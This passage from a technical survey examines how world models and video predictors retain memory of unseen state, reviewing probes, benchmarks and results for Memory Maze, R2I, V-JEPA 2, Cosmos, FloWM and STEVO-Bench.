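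A memory that was accurate can go out of date if things move, like the old sensor reading in the left-right example. *Facing Off World Model Backbones* (Deng, Park and Ahn, 2023) tested whether world models revise their memories in a simple two-dimensional world of keys and locked doors. Unlocking a door uses up a key, so a model must update its record of both to predict whether the next door will open. The paper compared the recurrent state-space model, a transformer and its own model, S4WM, which uses structured state-space layers. These layers update their memory by a linear rule that preserves information over long sequences. Despite the similar name, they are a different design from the recurrent state-space model. With seven keys, S4WM's error in predicting future images was 0.10, compared with 6.28 for the recurrent state-space model and 9.24 for the transformer. All three could almost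 perfectly reconstruct images they had just been given.

An agent with a complete record of its observations may still have to infer the hidden state from them. *POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 15 partially observable tasks, includes a version of Mine Sweeper in which each observation gives only the last square opened and the number of mines next to it. Suppose squares A and B are still closed. One open square touches both and has a count of 1, and another touches only A and has a count of 0. The mine must be under B, but the agent needs both observations to work this out.

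In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) use Battleship to distinguish perfect memory from seeing the full state. The ordinary player learns only whether the last shot hit a ship. A player with what they call "perfect memory" sees a grid of all past hits and misses, but still has to infer where the remaining ships could be. A third player sees the ships, and no amount of memory could match that player's score. For their benchmark, POBAX, they therefore set the ceiling for Battleship using a policy that acts optimally on its belief about where the ships are.

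### What the probe can read

Memory Maze's probe has four hidden layers, whereas many other studies use linear probes. In the designers' tests, a linear probe predicted walls poorly, and accuracy rose with depth up to four layers but hardly improved after that. A linear probe has little chance of predicting walls well because it would have to combine the latent with the agent's position to place them on a fixed map.

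Because the probe is so large, a high score may reflect the readout fallacy that Kalburge and Lengyel describe. The probe fails on an untrained network, so the useful information comes from training. But the network may have learned to preserve fragments of earlier views, which the probe then assembles into a map.

The result also depends on which part of the model the probe reads. When Deng and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, the recurrent state-space model scored 95.0% on the small maze's walls and S4WM only 88.4%. But the probe had read the output of S4WM's layers, which keep their memory in a separate internal state. That state is typically 64 times as large as the output, too large to probe in practice, so Deng and colleagues switched to a related kind of layer with a smaller internal state and probed that state directly. This model, S5WM, scored 98.3% on the small maze's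 walls and reduced the error on objects to 1.8, but it still reached only 81.8% on the large maze's walls.

The switch changed both the layers and where the probe read, so it can't show how much each contributed. *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (Samsami, Zholus and colleagues, 2024) provides cleaner evidence. It introduces R2I, an agent that replaces the recurrent network in DreamerV3 with state-space layers. In tasks that depend heavily on memory, learning could break down when the agent's policy received the layers' output, but not when it received their internal state. A low probe score on one vector is therefore weak evidence that the whole model has lost the information.

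### Memory and reward

Memory Maze tests whether memory limits an agent's reward by training a version of Dreamer whose world model must also predict the objects' positions. The ordinary probe leaves the world model's weights frozen, but here the prediction errors update them. The reward rose from 31.4 to 44.5 in the 11 × 11 maze, from 21.4 to 37.3 in the 13 × 13 maze, and from 5.6 to 14.7 in the largest. It rose only from 33.2 to 33.9 in the smallest maze, where the agent was already close to the maximum.

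The designers conclude that memory is the bottleneck. The recurrent network does seem able to hold more useful information than it does after ordinary training. However, the extra task may also have taught the model to judge an object's position better while the object was in view, so memory may not explain the whole gain.

The designers also compared Dreamer with IMPALA, an agent that has no world model and learns its memory and policy from reward. After 100 million steps, Dreamer scored higher in the smallest maze (33.2 to 23.4), but IMPALA scored higher in the largest (17.7 to 5.6). The designers conjecture that training on reward leads IMPALA to store only what the task requires, while Dreamer's world model stores as much as possible and so can't retain it for as long.

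This fits Lambrechts and colleagues' finding that training on reward tends to remove irrelevant information, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. IMPALA learned from 128 copies of the maze at once and Dreamer from 8, and the designers say the larger number was important for IMPALA's results in large mazes. They also didn't probe IMPALA's memory. Later results count against a strong version of the conjecture, because R2I, which like Dreamer learns by predicting images and rewards, has outscored IMPALA.

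*Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) gives the most recent scores. The first row below is for an agent that knows the layout from the start and always takes the shortest path.

| Agent | Training steps | 9 × 9 | 11 × 11 | 13 × 13 | 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout known | | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
| Human | | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
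| DreamerV3, memory carried over | 100 million | 32.7 | 33.0 | 22.1 | 6.0 |
| IMPALA | 400 million | 26.5 | 35.0 | 36.5 | 27.5 |
| R2I | 100 million | 32.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 20.3 |
| R2I | 400 million | 33.7 | 52.3 | 60.1 | 42.0 |
| R2I with test-time training | 400 million | 33.8 | 52.4 | 63.0 | 54.1 |

The human scores come from one experienced computer game player, who played ten episodes in each maze size. R2I beats this player in the three smaller sizes but not in the largest.

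### Memory in the weights

The score of 54.1 came from test-time training, in which the agent keeps learning during the test. At the start of each episode, it copies its trained weights. As it explores, it adjusts the copy by gradient descent on batches drawn half from the current episode and half from old training data. The image encoder and decoder stay frozen, while the parts that model changes over time adapt to the maze. The policy also trains on rollouts from the adjusted model. The next episode starts from the original weights.

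Burchi and colleagues checked that the benefit of test-time training came from the current episode and not just from extra computation. They used a two-dimensional version of Memory Maze, where the agent sees the 3 × 3 cells around it from above. In the largest 2D maze, R2I scored 171.6 without extra training, 171.7 with extra training on old data alone, and 244.3 when the batches included the current episode. In the original 3D maze, the advantage of test-time training grew during the episode and reached 53.7% more reward per step after 4,000 steps. We would expect this if the agent were accumulating knowledge of the maze.

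This agent stores some of its memory in its weights, which can't be recovered by probing the latent. The same latent can also mean different things in different episodes, because the network that processes it has changed. A probe trained across many episodes could therefore fail even if the agent remembered the maze well. In Nayebi's no-aliasing bound, the memory $M(h)$ of such an agent includes both the latent and the adjusted weights.

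Some of the gain in reward may come from the policy learning habits that suit the particular maze, rather than from better memory of the layout. But the adjusted world model also predicts better. In the largest maze, test-time training reduced the average divergence between R2I's predicted and actual latents from 54.2 to 29.3.

### Recalling images

Another way to test memory is to ask a model to predict what the agent will see when it returns to a place. Deng and colleagues built mazes of two, four and ten rooms with the Memory Maze software. A scripted walker tours all the rooms and then goes round again. The model sees the first tour and must predict the images of the second from the actions alone. The first tour shows the whole maze and nothing moves, so a model with perfect memory could predict almost every image accurately. These are the squared errors:

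| Model | Two rooms, 200 steps | Four rooms, 500 steps | Ten rooms, 900 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state-space model | 62.2 | 219.4 | 323.1 |
| Transformer | 62.9 | 224.4 | 360.4 |
| S4WM | 27.3 | 44.0 | 224.4 |
| S5WM | 10.6 | 19.2 | 159.2 |

The recurrent state-space model beat S4WM on the wall probe, but here its error in four rooms is five times S4WM's. It predicted the broad layout correctly but made many mistakes about wall colours and the colours and positions of objects. The wall probe ignores colours, and for S4WM it read only the output. A rollout uses all of the model's memory, wherever it is stored, but it also requires accurate dynamics and a good decoder, so a wrong image doesn't prove that the model forgot the room.

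The transformer did poorly mainly because it stored its internal states from only the last 128 steps. When Deng and colleagues increased this to 512, its error in four rooms fell from 224.4 to 38.4. Much of its memory is therefore a stored history rather than a compact latent.

Po, Nitzan and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context State-Space Video World Models*, separated recall of earlier images from prediction of new views. In their retrieval task, the model sees 400 frames and then has to generate the images for the same path in reverse. In their reasoning task, it sees 576 frames and then has to predict 224 more along a new path. The scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios, on which 10 more points mean a tenfold smaller squared error:

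| Model | Retrieval | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba2, a state-space model | 20.4 | 26.4 |
| Transformer trained on 192 frames | 26.4 | 27.1 |
| Po and colleagues' model | 30.8 | 28.2 |
| Transformer with access to all frames | 32.6 | 28.8 |

The last transformer has literally perfect memory because it can consult every earlier frame, but it still does worse on new paths than on retraced ones. To predict a view from a new position, it has to combine several old views, and the path may also lead to places it has never seen. The models differ much less on the reasoning task, so that task is less useful for ranking their memories. In both tasks, the models receive the agent's position with each frame, so they don't have to work out where they are.

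*On Memory* (Laird and Clark, 2025) compares 20 ways of adding memory to a transformer in two-room mazes. Each model processed a sequence and then had to predict it again from its opening frames. Over ten steps, the best design raised structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images are, from 0.70 to 0.78. Reducing the error in the latent did not always improve the images, and one design lowered that error from 1.09 to 1.01 while structural similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.68. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, but Laird and Clark saw signs in the generated images that some latents had lost detail, which a low latent error can hide.

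### Tasks that reward memory

Agents can do well without memory on some tasks that seem to require it. In POPGym, Morad and colleagues compared 13 kinds of network, including one without memory as a lower bound. Agents without memory were competitive in some navigation tasks. In a maze without loops, for example, an agent can reach every part by following a wall. In Concentration, POPGym's card-matching game, a good player does have to remember where the cards are. But Samsami and colleagues note that the standard agents with memory did no better than the network without it, apparently because they had all learned a strategy that didn't use memory.

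Tao and colleagues propose that a benchmark task should be *memory improvable*, meaning that an agent with more information about the state does better than one with less, when other factors are roughly equal. The gap between their scores is the most that better memory could be expected to add. Some popular tasks fail this test. Agents with recurrent networks that saw only part of the state often controlled simulated walking robots better than memoryless agents that saw all of it. Since the full state leaves nothing to remember, the recurrent network must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making learning easier. Tao and colleagues also found that scores changed with the width of the network and the number of simulations running in parallel, so they recommend holding both constant when comparing agents.

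POBAX selected tasks on which the better informed agent clearly outscored the less informed one. Three learning methods with memory all scored between the two, so their gains probably came from memory. Memory Maze includes an informed agent for comparison, which scored 87.7 points in the largest maze, but no memoryless agent. It is therefore hard to tell whether Dreamer's 5.6 points in that maze required any memory of the layout, since a wandering agent will sometimes come across the right object.

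### What a reward leaves open

An agent can earn a low reward for reasons other than forgetting. In the two-dimensional version of the largest maze, R2I earned 55% of the maximum after 100 million training steps, compared with 23% in 3D. Burchi and colleagues point out that in 3D the same place looks different from each angle. Part of the difficulty in 3D may therefore be recognising a place, which an agent must do before it can use what it remembers.

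A model can also predict images better than another yet earn less reward. In the largest 3D maze, DreamerV3 outperformed the longer-trained R2I on all four of Burchi and colleagues' image measures, but earned 6.0 points to R2I's 42.0. The comparison may favour DreamerV3 if each model was tested on images from its own agent, because an agent that stays in one area sees fewer new things and so produces images that are easier to predict. R2I's latents may also lack visual detail but contain the routes and object positions needed to earn points.

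Measuring how much of the maze R2I remembers when it scores 54.1 would require running the wall and object probes on the internal state of its layers. Test-time training makes this harder because each episode has its own weights. One solution would be to freeze the adjusted weights late in an episode, start from an empty latent, and have the model predict views of rooms it had visited earlier. Any correct predictions about that particular maze, beyond what the original weights could predict from the same start, would have to come from the adjusted weights.

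## Hidden objects inside video predictors

The walls and objects in a maze stay where the agent left them, but a ball that rolls behind a box may keep moving. A model has to remember that the ball exists and work out where it is now. Xie and Alanwar tested whether video models trained on ordinary footage do this in *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026).

The main model studied was V-JEPA 2, a joint-embedding predictive architecture for video. It cuts a clip into small patches that each span two frames. Training hides about 90% of the picture, and each hidden region stays hidden for the whole clip. An encoder turns the visible patches into vectors called tokens, and a predictor estimates the tokens for the hidden patches.

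### Two worlds with one visible past

Xie and Alanwar rendered short clips in which a ball moves along a row in front of a textured background. Halfway through, the ball either continues or vanishes. The two versions differ only after that moment, and only inside the band along which the ball would travel. The encoder receives about half a second of the ball's motion and then everything except the band, so its input is the same for both versions, and the predictor fills in the band.

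Let $\hat z$ be the predicted tokens at the ball's expected position. The encoder processes both complete videos to give reference tokens $z_{\text{present}}$ and $z_{\text{absent}}$ for the same position. The test counts the ball as kept if $\hat z$ is closer to $z_{\text{present}}$ than to $z_{\text{absent}}$. Each percentage below is a share of 60 scenes, not a probability the model assigns.

A predictor with no memory would score below 50%, because it would fill the band with background, making its prediction closer to the empty world. Xie and Alanwar therefore ran a control with the same mask but no ball in the video. The table gives the share of scenes in which the prediction was closer to the world with the ball, for three sizes of V-JEPA 2 from ViT-L (the smallest) to ViT-g. The first column covers the first two hidden frames.

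| Seconds hidden | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball, ViT-L | 58% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Moving ball, ViT-H | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% |
| Moving ball, ViT-g | 98% | 17% | 10% | 3% |
| Moving ball, ViT-H, control | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Stationary ball, ViT-H | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% |
| Stationary ball, ViT-H, control | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% |

All three models lose a moving ball almost at once but keep a stationary one in some scenes. From 0.53 seconds onwards, ViT-H averaged 41%, ViT-L 16% and ViT-g 13%. Copying the tokens from the last view of the stationary ball would have scored 97% or 98%.

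### Filling in from the surroundings

V-JEPA 2 never saw this kind of mask in training, because its training masks hide a region from the start of the clip. To check whether the unfamiliar mask caused the failure, Xie and Alanwar hid a block in every frame and let the ball roll into it after 2.1 seconds in view. This helped a little. The share at 0.27 seconds rose to 52% for ViT-H and 33% for ViT-g, but no model exceeded 30% after that.

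They then hid a random 90% of the remaining picture, as in training, but left the ball's approach visible. ViT-H now kept the moving ball in at least 87% of scenes up to 1.07 seconds, before dropping to 27% at the next step. Its control fell to 2% after the first two frames. The other two models still lost the ball within 0.3 seconds.

ViT-H can keep predicting a moving ball's position for about a second, but it doesn't do so when most of the frame is visible. Xie and Alanwar suggest that a visible frame lets the predictor fill in a hidden region from the background around it at the same moment, without using earlier frames. In another test, which fits this idea, the last four frames showed the ball again, and only the hidden step next to them changed, from 0% to 15%. A predictor that connected the two sightings would have placed the ball at every hidden step.

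### What survives the decision

A two-way decision can flip because of a tiny change in the prediction. Xie and Alanwar therefore also report a signed distance:

$$e=\frac{\lVert\hat z-z_{\text{absent}}\rVert_1-\lVert\hat z-z_{\text{present}}\rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}}-z_{\text{absent}}\rVert_1}$$

The value $e$ is positive when the prediction is closer to the world with the ball than to the one without it, and zero when it is equally far from both. For ViT-H and a moving ball, $e$ fell from +0.014 to −0.030 between the first two steps. That small change took the decision from 92% to 0%. The control, a prediction made with no ball in the past, had an $e$ of −0.094, so the two predictions still differed.

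Errors that have nothing to do with the ball also pull $e$ towards zero, because they add to both distances. A projection onto the line between the two worlds avoids this:

$$\alpha=\frac{\langle\hat z-z_{\text{absent}},\,z_{\text{present}}-z_{\text{absent}}\rangle}{\lVert z_{\text{present}}-z_{\text{absent}}\rVert^2}$$

Here 0 is the empty world and 1 is the world with the ball. The last column compares how far the prediction and a copy of the last view rise above the control. In the last two rows, an opaque box closes over the ball, carries it along and then opens.

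| ViT-H | Seconds hidden | Prediction | Control | Copy of last view | Share of the copy's rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 40% |
| Moving ball | 2.93 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 50% |
| Stationary ball | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 38% |
| Stationary ball | 2.93 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 37% |
| Ball in a moving box | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 41% |
| Ball in a moving box | 2.93 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 14% |

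A trace of the ball therefore remains for almost three seconds after the decision no longer favors the ball. A ball that left the frame when the mask began produced almost the same value as no ball, so the trace does not come merely from a ball having been in the scene.

The decision may also treat doubt about the ball's position as a prediction that the ball is gone. V-JEPA 2 is trained to minimise absolute error, so its best output is the median of the possible values. If a predictor gave a ball a 40% chance of being at one spot, its best output there would be plain background. A moving ball whose position had become uncertain could then count as absent everywhere. This explanation is less convincing for a ball that had stopped or was inside a visible box. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that they have not calibrated their measures on a predictor with a known posterior, which would show how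 each measure relates to a belief.

### The encoder and the predictor

In the box experiment, when the box never opened, a linear probe on the encoder's tokens for the closed box classified whether it contained a ball with 91% to 100% accuracy for the full 3.5 seconds. Nothing in the current frame reveals this, so the tokens carry hidden state. The encoder doesn't have to carry this information from step to step, because it processes the whole clip at once and has access to the frames in which the ball was visible.

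The predictor received the same clip up to the moment the box opened and had to fill in the box's interior. Its prediction was closer to the world with the ball in 5% of scenes after 0.53 seconds, 2% after 1.07 seconds and none after that. Comparing a trained probe with a distance rule may not be fair, so Xie and Alanwar also trained a probe to recognise the ball in the encoder's tokens and applied it unchanged to the predictor's output. It found the ball in 2% of scenes at 0.53 seconds and in none afterwards.

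A probe trained on the predictor's output could distinguish scenes with a ball in the box from scenes where the box had always been empty, or where the ball had left the frame, with at least 99% accuracy. The output therefore depends on earlier events that are no longer visible, but it lacks the pattern that the encoder uses for a ball at that position. A planner that read predicted tokens the same way as observed ones would rely on that pattern.

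The encoder is not always the stronger part. Xie and Alanwar also drew coins onto the open palms of real hands in first-person video. A probe could detect the coin from the encoder's tokens with 75% to 89% accuracy while the palm was open, but only 56% to 59% once the hand had closed, where chance is 50%. The tokens therefore gave the predictor little information about the hidden coin.

### How masks and data change what persists

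Further training made the models represent hidden objects for longer, and the type of object they continued to represent depended on the training masks and videos. After 16,000 more training steps with V-JEPA's usual kind of mask, ViT-L continued to represent a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds after it was hidden, but still lost stationary ones. When training also included masks that hide a region only from some moment onwards, the model represented a stationary ball until the end of the clip, but tended to represent a moving ball as stopped where it was last visible.

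These results show that a model trained to predict latents can still retain information about hidden objects. They also suggest that masks alone do not explain the released model's failure, since training with the usual masks produced this ability here. Xie and Alanwar's training differed from the original in other ways, such as clip length, and they did not test those differences separately.

The model needed training on container scenes to predict objects hidden in containers. Xie and Alanwar trained only ViT-H's predictor, for 3,000 steps, on synthetic scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. It then predicted the ball in 100% of test scenes at every delay up to 2.93 seconds, while controls scored 2% or below. The test scenes came from the same renderer as the training scenes, so the perfect score is not surprising. With backgrounds taken from natural video, the predictor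 scored 85% to 97%.

The training may have created a fixed expectation more than a belief that responds to evidence. In the earlier test that reveals the last four frames, Xie and Alanwar showed this predictor that the ball was gone, but it still placed the ball in the band in 65% to 100% of scenes during the first 1.6 seconds. The model trained with partly hidden natural video dropped to 5% by 0.8 seconds when the end of the clip showed no ball.

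Another control weakens the claim that predictors learn permanence from training. Xie and Alanwar trained a predictor on scenes in which every object jumps to a random position in every frame, so only the background persists. The predictor still kept a stationary ball in at least 88% of test scenes, and a moving one in 58% at 1.07 seconds. Familiarity with the renderer and a tendency to copy what was visible can therefore raise the score even when the training data contains no objects that persist.

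A predictor trained on clips of real hands learned a shortcut because its training examples included only hands that held a coin and hands that never did. On held-out clips, it predicted a coin in 75% of the hands that still held one, but also in every hand whose coin had been removed before the hand closed. Training the encoder as well, and adding removed coins and synthetic containers to the examples, fixed this on the eight held-out events from the same dataset. Only three of those events included a removed coin, so the result suggests that these changes help but does not show how reliable the model would be.

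### IntPhys as a measure of permanence

A widely used test of object permanence compares a model's prediction errors on possible and impossible videos. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to the first V-JEPA. The model is given a few frames and predicts the encoder's latents for the frames that follow. Its "surprise" is the distance between the predicted and actual latents. It passes if its average surprise is higher for the impossible video, such as one in which a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out. V-JEPA passed on 98% of pairs from the IntPhys benchmark, while untrained networks scored close to 50%.

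The test requires little memory. With the shortest context Garrido and colleagues used, the model receives two frames, about a quarter of a second, and predicts the next fourteen. If those two frames begin after the ball has gone behind the screen, they contain no evidence that it exists. Garrido and colleagues suggest that short contexts may work better because predicting a visible object far ahead is easier than remembering one that has disappeared. The protocol also hides every future frame completely, so the predictor can't use a gap's surroundings to fill it in, which V-JEPA 2 apparently does.

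Xie and Alanwar compared the IntPhys benchmark with their own test. The released ViT-H scored 84.2% on IntPhys, and the 3,000 steps of container training raised this to 93.3%. They then trained other predictors in the same renderer without the container masks. In the table, the benchmark scores of these three new predictors are averages over three training runs. The "minimum" rule uses the lowest surprise over several context lengths.

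| ViT-H predictor | IntPhys, two frames | IntPhys, minimum | Moving ball kept at 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 84.2% | 70.0% | 3% |
| Trained on moving objects | 94.3% | 93.3% | 88% |
| Trained on motionless objects | 93.8% | 90.6% | 18% |
| Trained on objects that jump at random | 88.7% | 91.0% | 58% |

The predictor trained on motionless objects gained almost as much on the two-frame benchmark as the one trained on moving objects, even though it usually lost a moving ball. None of the three new predictors kept a ball in a closed box in more than 30% of scenes, so the benchmark gain from container training did not require a belief about containers. The results also depended on the rule for computing surprise. With two frames, the predictor trained on motionless objects scored about 5 points higher than the one trained on objects that jump, but under the minimum rule they scored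 about the same.

Training that improves a model's memory for objects also doesn't necessarily improve its IntPhys score much. Extra training extended ViT-L's memory for moving balls by more than a second, but raised its IntPhys score only from 61.4% to between 62.5% and 64.2%. The models that learned to track coins in real hands fell to 27% and 31% on IntPhys, below chance.

Xie and Alanwar's version of the minimum rule does not reproduce published scores, which range from 87% to 98% for V-JEPA models, so their comparison supports only limited conclusions about the benchmark in general. The two-frame results still show that a higher IntPhys score can come from something other than keeping track of hidden objects.

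### VideoMAE and Cosmos

Xie and Alanwar adapted their test to two other kinds of video model. One of them, VideoMAE, reconstructs missing pixels instead of latents. Its large version reconstructed the biggest ball for 0.3 seconds after it disappeared and smaller balls hardly at all, while the base versions retained almost nothing. Controls exposed a flaw in an early version of this test, which used a ball of one flat colour. VideoMAE appeared to retain a ball it had never seen in at least 73% of scenes. This happened because of how its training target treats flat patches, and using a ball with a checked pattern fixed it.

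Cosmos-Predict1-4B works more like a language model, turning video into discrete tokens and predicting them in order. In the test, a box closed over a ball, hid it for one or two seconds and then opened. Xie and Alanwar measured how strongly the model favoured tokens showing the ball in the open box over tokens showing the box empty. They subtracted the same measure for a control scene, so a positive number indicates memory.

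| Box | Seconds hidden | Compared with a box that never held a ball | Compared with a ball that left the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1.07 | +35.8 nats | +20.7 nats |
| Stationary | 2.13 | +38.7 nats | +18.7 nats |
| Moving | 1.07 | +20.1 nats | −2.7 nats |
| Moving | 2.13 | +18.2 nats | −10.3 nats |

Cosmos keeps track of a hidden object that stays in place but not one that a container carries away. The first control alone would suggest that it tracks a ball in either box, but the second shows that, for the moving box, a ball shown earlier only makes Cosmos predict one somewhere. The released V-JEPA 2 also fails on the carried object. The negative numbers remain unexplained. Xie and Alanwar ran Cosmos on only 30 scenes per condition and at a lower resolution than its training videos, so its results are weaker evidence than those for V-JEPA 2.

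All these belief scores come from simple rendered scenes. Xie and Alanwar did not run the two-world test on real footage of objects passing behind others. They also did not test newer models in the family, such as V-JEPA 2-AC, which takes actions as input and is used for planning.

### Other places to read a video model

Because of the encoder–predictor gap, it matters which part of a model a study examines. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) probes every layer of V-JEPA 2's frozen encoder but not its predictor. It can find where the encoder represents motion, but it cannot detect that the predictor stops representing a hidden ball. Benchmarks such as WRBench examine only the finished video after the camera returns to a scene. *World Observer* (2026) criticises these benchmarks for relying on a vision-language model as the judge.

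Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) probed video diffusion models in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* by running the generation process backwards from existing videos and recording the activations at each layer. Linear probes on the best model's activations distinguished possible from impossible clips with about 81% accuracy, averaged over IntPhys and a second benchmark. The same kind of probe scored 50% on the compressed video that the model takes as input. The researchers concluded that the physical signal arises inside the model, even though such models generate videos that break physical laws.

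*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) showed that the input already contains much of this signal. After one fixed nonlinear step, which measures how much each part of the compressed video changes between frames, a linear readout picked the impossible clip in 78% of IntPhys pairs. Choosing between two clips is easier than judging one clip alone, so the 78% is not directly comparable with the 81%, but it does show that the input carries some signal.

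Ghorbani also studied models that turn a sentence into human movement. At each step, these models estimate the finished motion. Probes at first seemed to find more information about balance and flight in the internal layers than in that estimate, but when the readouts were tuned equally well, the layers added at most 0.01 to the score. The only clear exception was the fall rate of jumps, for which the layers added about 0.08 in $R^2$ in the early steps.

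This warning applies to any comparison between a model's internal states and its output. Xie and Alanwar partly address it by applying the encoder's own probe to both. Their newly trained probe also confirms Ghorbani's point, because it found information about the past in a predictor output that had seemed to lack it. Esmati and colleagues' result also does not test memory. Their models process the complete clip, including the impossible event, so they can judge it correctly without tracking an object while it is hidden.

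### A memory laid out as a map

Xie and Alanwar say that the first control they would add is a model with built-in memory, to find out how high a good model can score. FloWM is a model of this kind, although the tests of its memory took another form. Lillemark, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Equivariant World Models*, designed it for worlds in which objects keep moving out of sight. Its memory is a map of the floor centred on the agent, with 33 × 33 cells that each hold 256 learned features. There are five copies of the map, one for each built-in velocity $\nu$: standing still, or moving one cell per step in one of the four directions along the grid. Each copy updates as follows:

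$$h_{t+1}(\nu)=T_{a_t}^{-1}\,\psi_1(\nu)\cdot U\big[h_t(\nu);\,E[f_t,h_t](\nu)\big]$$

The encoder $E$ processes the current frame $f_t$, and $U$ writes the result into the cells in view. Then $\psi_1(\nu)$ shifts each copy of the map by its own velocity $\nu$, and $T_{a_t}^{-1}$ shifts or turns the whole map to compensate for the agent's action $a_t$. A block's features in the copy that moves east keep moving east while the agent looks elsewhere. A learned layer mixes the copies, so a block can change direction when it hits a wall.

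The test world is a room of coloured blocks that slide across the floor and bounce off the walls. Each model receives 70 frames and then predicts the next 70, with only the agent's actions as further input. FloWM's mean squared error was 0.0006, compared with 0.012 for a diffusion transformer and 0.016 for DreamerV3's recurrent state-space model. Without the moving copies, FloWM's error was about 13 times larger.

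Lillemark and colleagues also trained probes to identify each block's position. The probes were right 96% of the time for FloWM and less than 1% of the time for two diffusion models. They read all of FloWM's memory but only one middle layer of each diffusion model, so the diffusion models may have kept position information that the probes missed.

### Stored positions and computed positions

McMillen and Yilmaz (2026), in *Grid or Nodes?*, asked how much of FloWM's score comes from its memory and how much from the probe. They rebuilt the original probe, a convolutional network that takes the whole map as input and has 7 million parameters for each block colour, more than half as many as FloWM. They compared it with a linear probe of 1,282 parameters that evaluates each cell using only that cell's features. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the exact cell.

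| Probe | Blocks in view | Blocks out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 96.5% | 88.6% |
| Single-cell | 95.7% | 66.1% |

"In view" means that the camera would be pointing at the block, although the models receive no frames during this phase. The cell where an in-view block stands is almost always enough to identify it. For about a quarter of the out-of-view blocks that the convolutional probe finds, a simple reading of the correct cell isn't enough, and the probe has to combine features from several cells or combine them nonlinearly. The probe then computes part of the answer, though the map still contains the information. McMillen and Yilmaz point out that their two probes differ in both size and reach, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

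The higher scores for blocks in view are odd, since the model sees neither group. The advantage remained about 7.5 points when McMillen and Yilmaz compared blocks that had gone unseen for equally long. They attribute it to a step they call write-back, in which FloWM renders its predicted frame and writes it into the map as if it were a real observation. When a block entered the camera's view during prediction, the probe's accuracy rose from 89.6% to 94.2%. The rendered frame comes from the memory itself, so it can't add information about the block, but it can make existing information easier for the probe to read. McMillen and Yilmaz therefore compare memories only on blocks out of view.

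### Motion outside the built-in velocities

For comparison, McMillen and Yilmaz built a tracker that stores each block's position and velocity as numbers and updates them with a Kalman filter. The simulator gives the tracker the pixels that belong to each block, the block's position (with about one pixel of noise) and the positions of the walls, so the tracker does not have to work these out from images. At the end, the simulator also provides the blocks' true identities. On the original task, the tracker found 90.8% of out-of-view blocks with 14 kilobytes of memory, while FloWM needs 5.6 megabytes. McMillen and Yilmaz do not count the tracker's 2-point lead as a win, because FloWM scores lower with their rebuilt probe than it did with the original.

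They then let blocks move diagonally or at two cells per step. These are the results for blocks out of view:

| Model | Built-in velocities | Diagonal | Two cells per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FloWM, released | 72.7% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| FloWM, fine-tuned on the new motion | 39.1% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Tracker, allowed speeds 0 and 1 | 89.9% | 93.1% | 4.9% |
| Tracker, allowed speeds 0, 1 and 2 | 91.0% | 94.1% | 93.9% |

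No copy of FloWM's map moves diagonally, and fine-tuning did little to make up for that. The released model's image error was also 23 times higher on the new videos, so the probe alone does not explain the failure. A version trained from scratch did no better. However, McMillen and Yilmaz's training also fell short of the published result on the original task, so better training might still enable FloWM to combine its copies. Covering every velocity in the new videos with built-in shifts would take 25 copies.

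The tracker has built-in assumptions too. It rounds each block's speed along each axis to one of the allowed values, because a small velocity error becomes a large position error after a long time out of sight. Without rounding, it found only 47% of out-of-view blocks on the original task. On the fast blocks, however, rounding to the wrong speeds reduced the share it found from about 60% to 5%.

The experiment covers one simulated room and one released FloWM model, and the tracker's scores depend on help that no robot would have. The scores show what a compact memory could hold if perception were solved, but they don't show that a learned version would do as well.

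FloWM did better than the tracker in one respect, which was finding blocks that had appeared in only one frame. After 100 or more steps, it found 30% of them, while the tracker, which had a position for each block but no velocity, found fewer than 1%. In a separate set of videos, when FloWM's answer matched one of the four places such a block could have reached, it was the correct place 89% of the time. McMillen and Yilmaz have not identified the cue FloWM uses. It could be a glimpse of the block too small to meet their 12-pixel threshold, or the block's absence from neighbouring frames, which rules out some directions of motion.

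## Generated video: whether unseen parts of a scene keep changing

Outside researchers cannot probe closed video generators such as Veo 3, Sora 2 Pro and Genie 3, but they can study the videos these models produce. A common test shows a process, such as water pouring into a glass, blocks the view or turns the camera away, and then shows the glass again. If the process continued out of sight, the glass should now be fuller.

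The test requires a model to remember how a red candle looked and infer how much of it has burned since. Replaying the last view takes only memory, which is all that the image-recall tests in static mazes could measure.

### STEVO-Bench

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) introduced STEVO-Bench, which tests whether unseen parts of a scene keep changing in generated video. Its 225 tasks fall into six categories, including continuous processes, simple motion, and the expected behaviour of people and animals. Each task gives the model a starting image, an instruction that starts a process, such as having a finger tip over the first domino, and an instruction that interrupts the view. General video models have to add a curtain or a piece of cardboard, or switch off the lights, while camera-controlled models have to turn the camera away and back.

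Five automatic verifiers based on Gemini 3.1 Pro each judge one aspect of the video. Two check whether the process started and whether the object went out of sight. The others check whether the process advanced while hidden (progress), whether anything physically impossible happened, and whether the scene otherwise stayed the same (coherence). A video succeeds only if it passes all five checks.

| Model | Object hidden | Progress | Coherence | Success |
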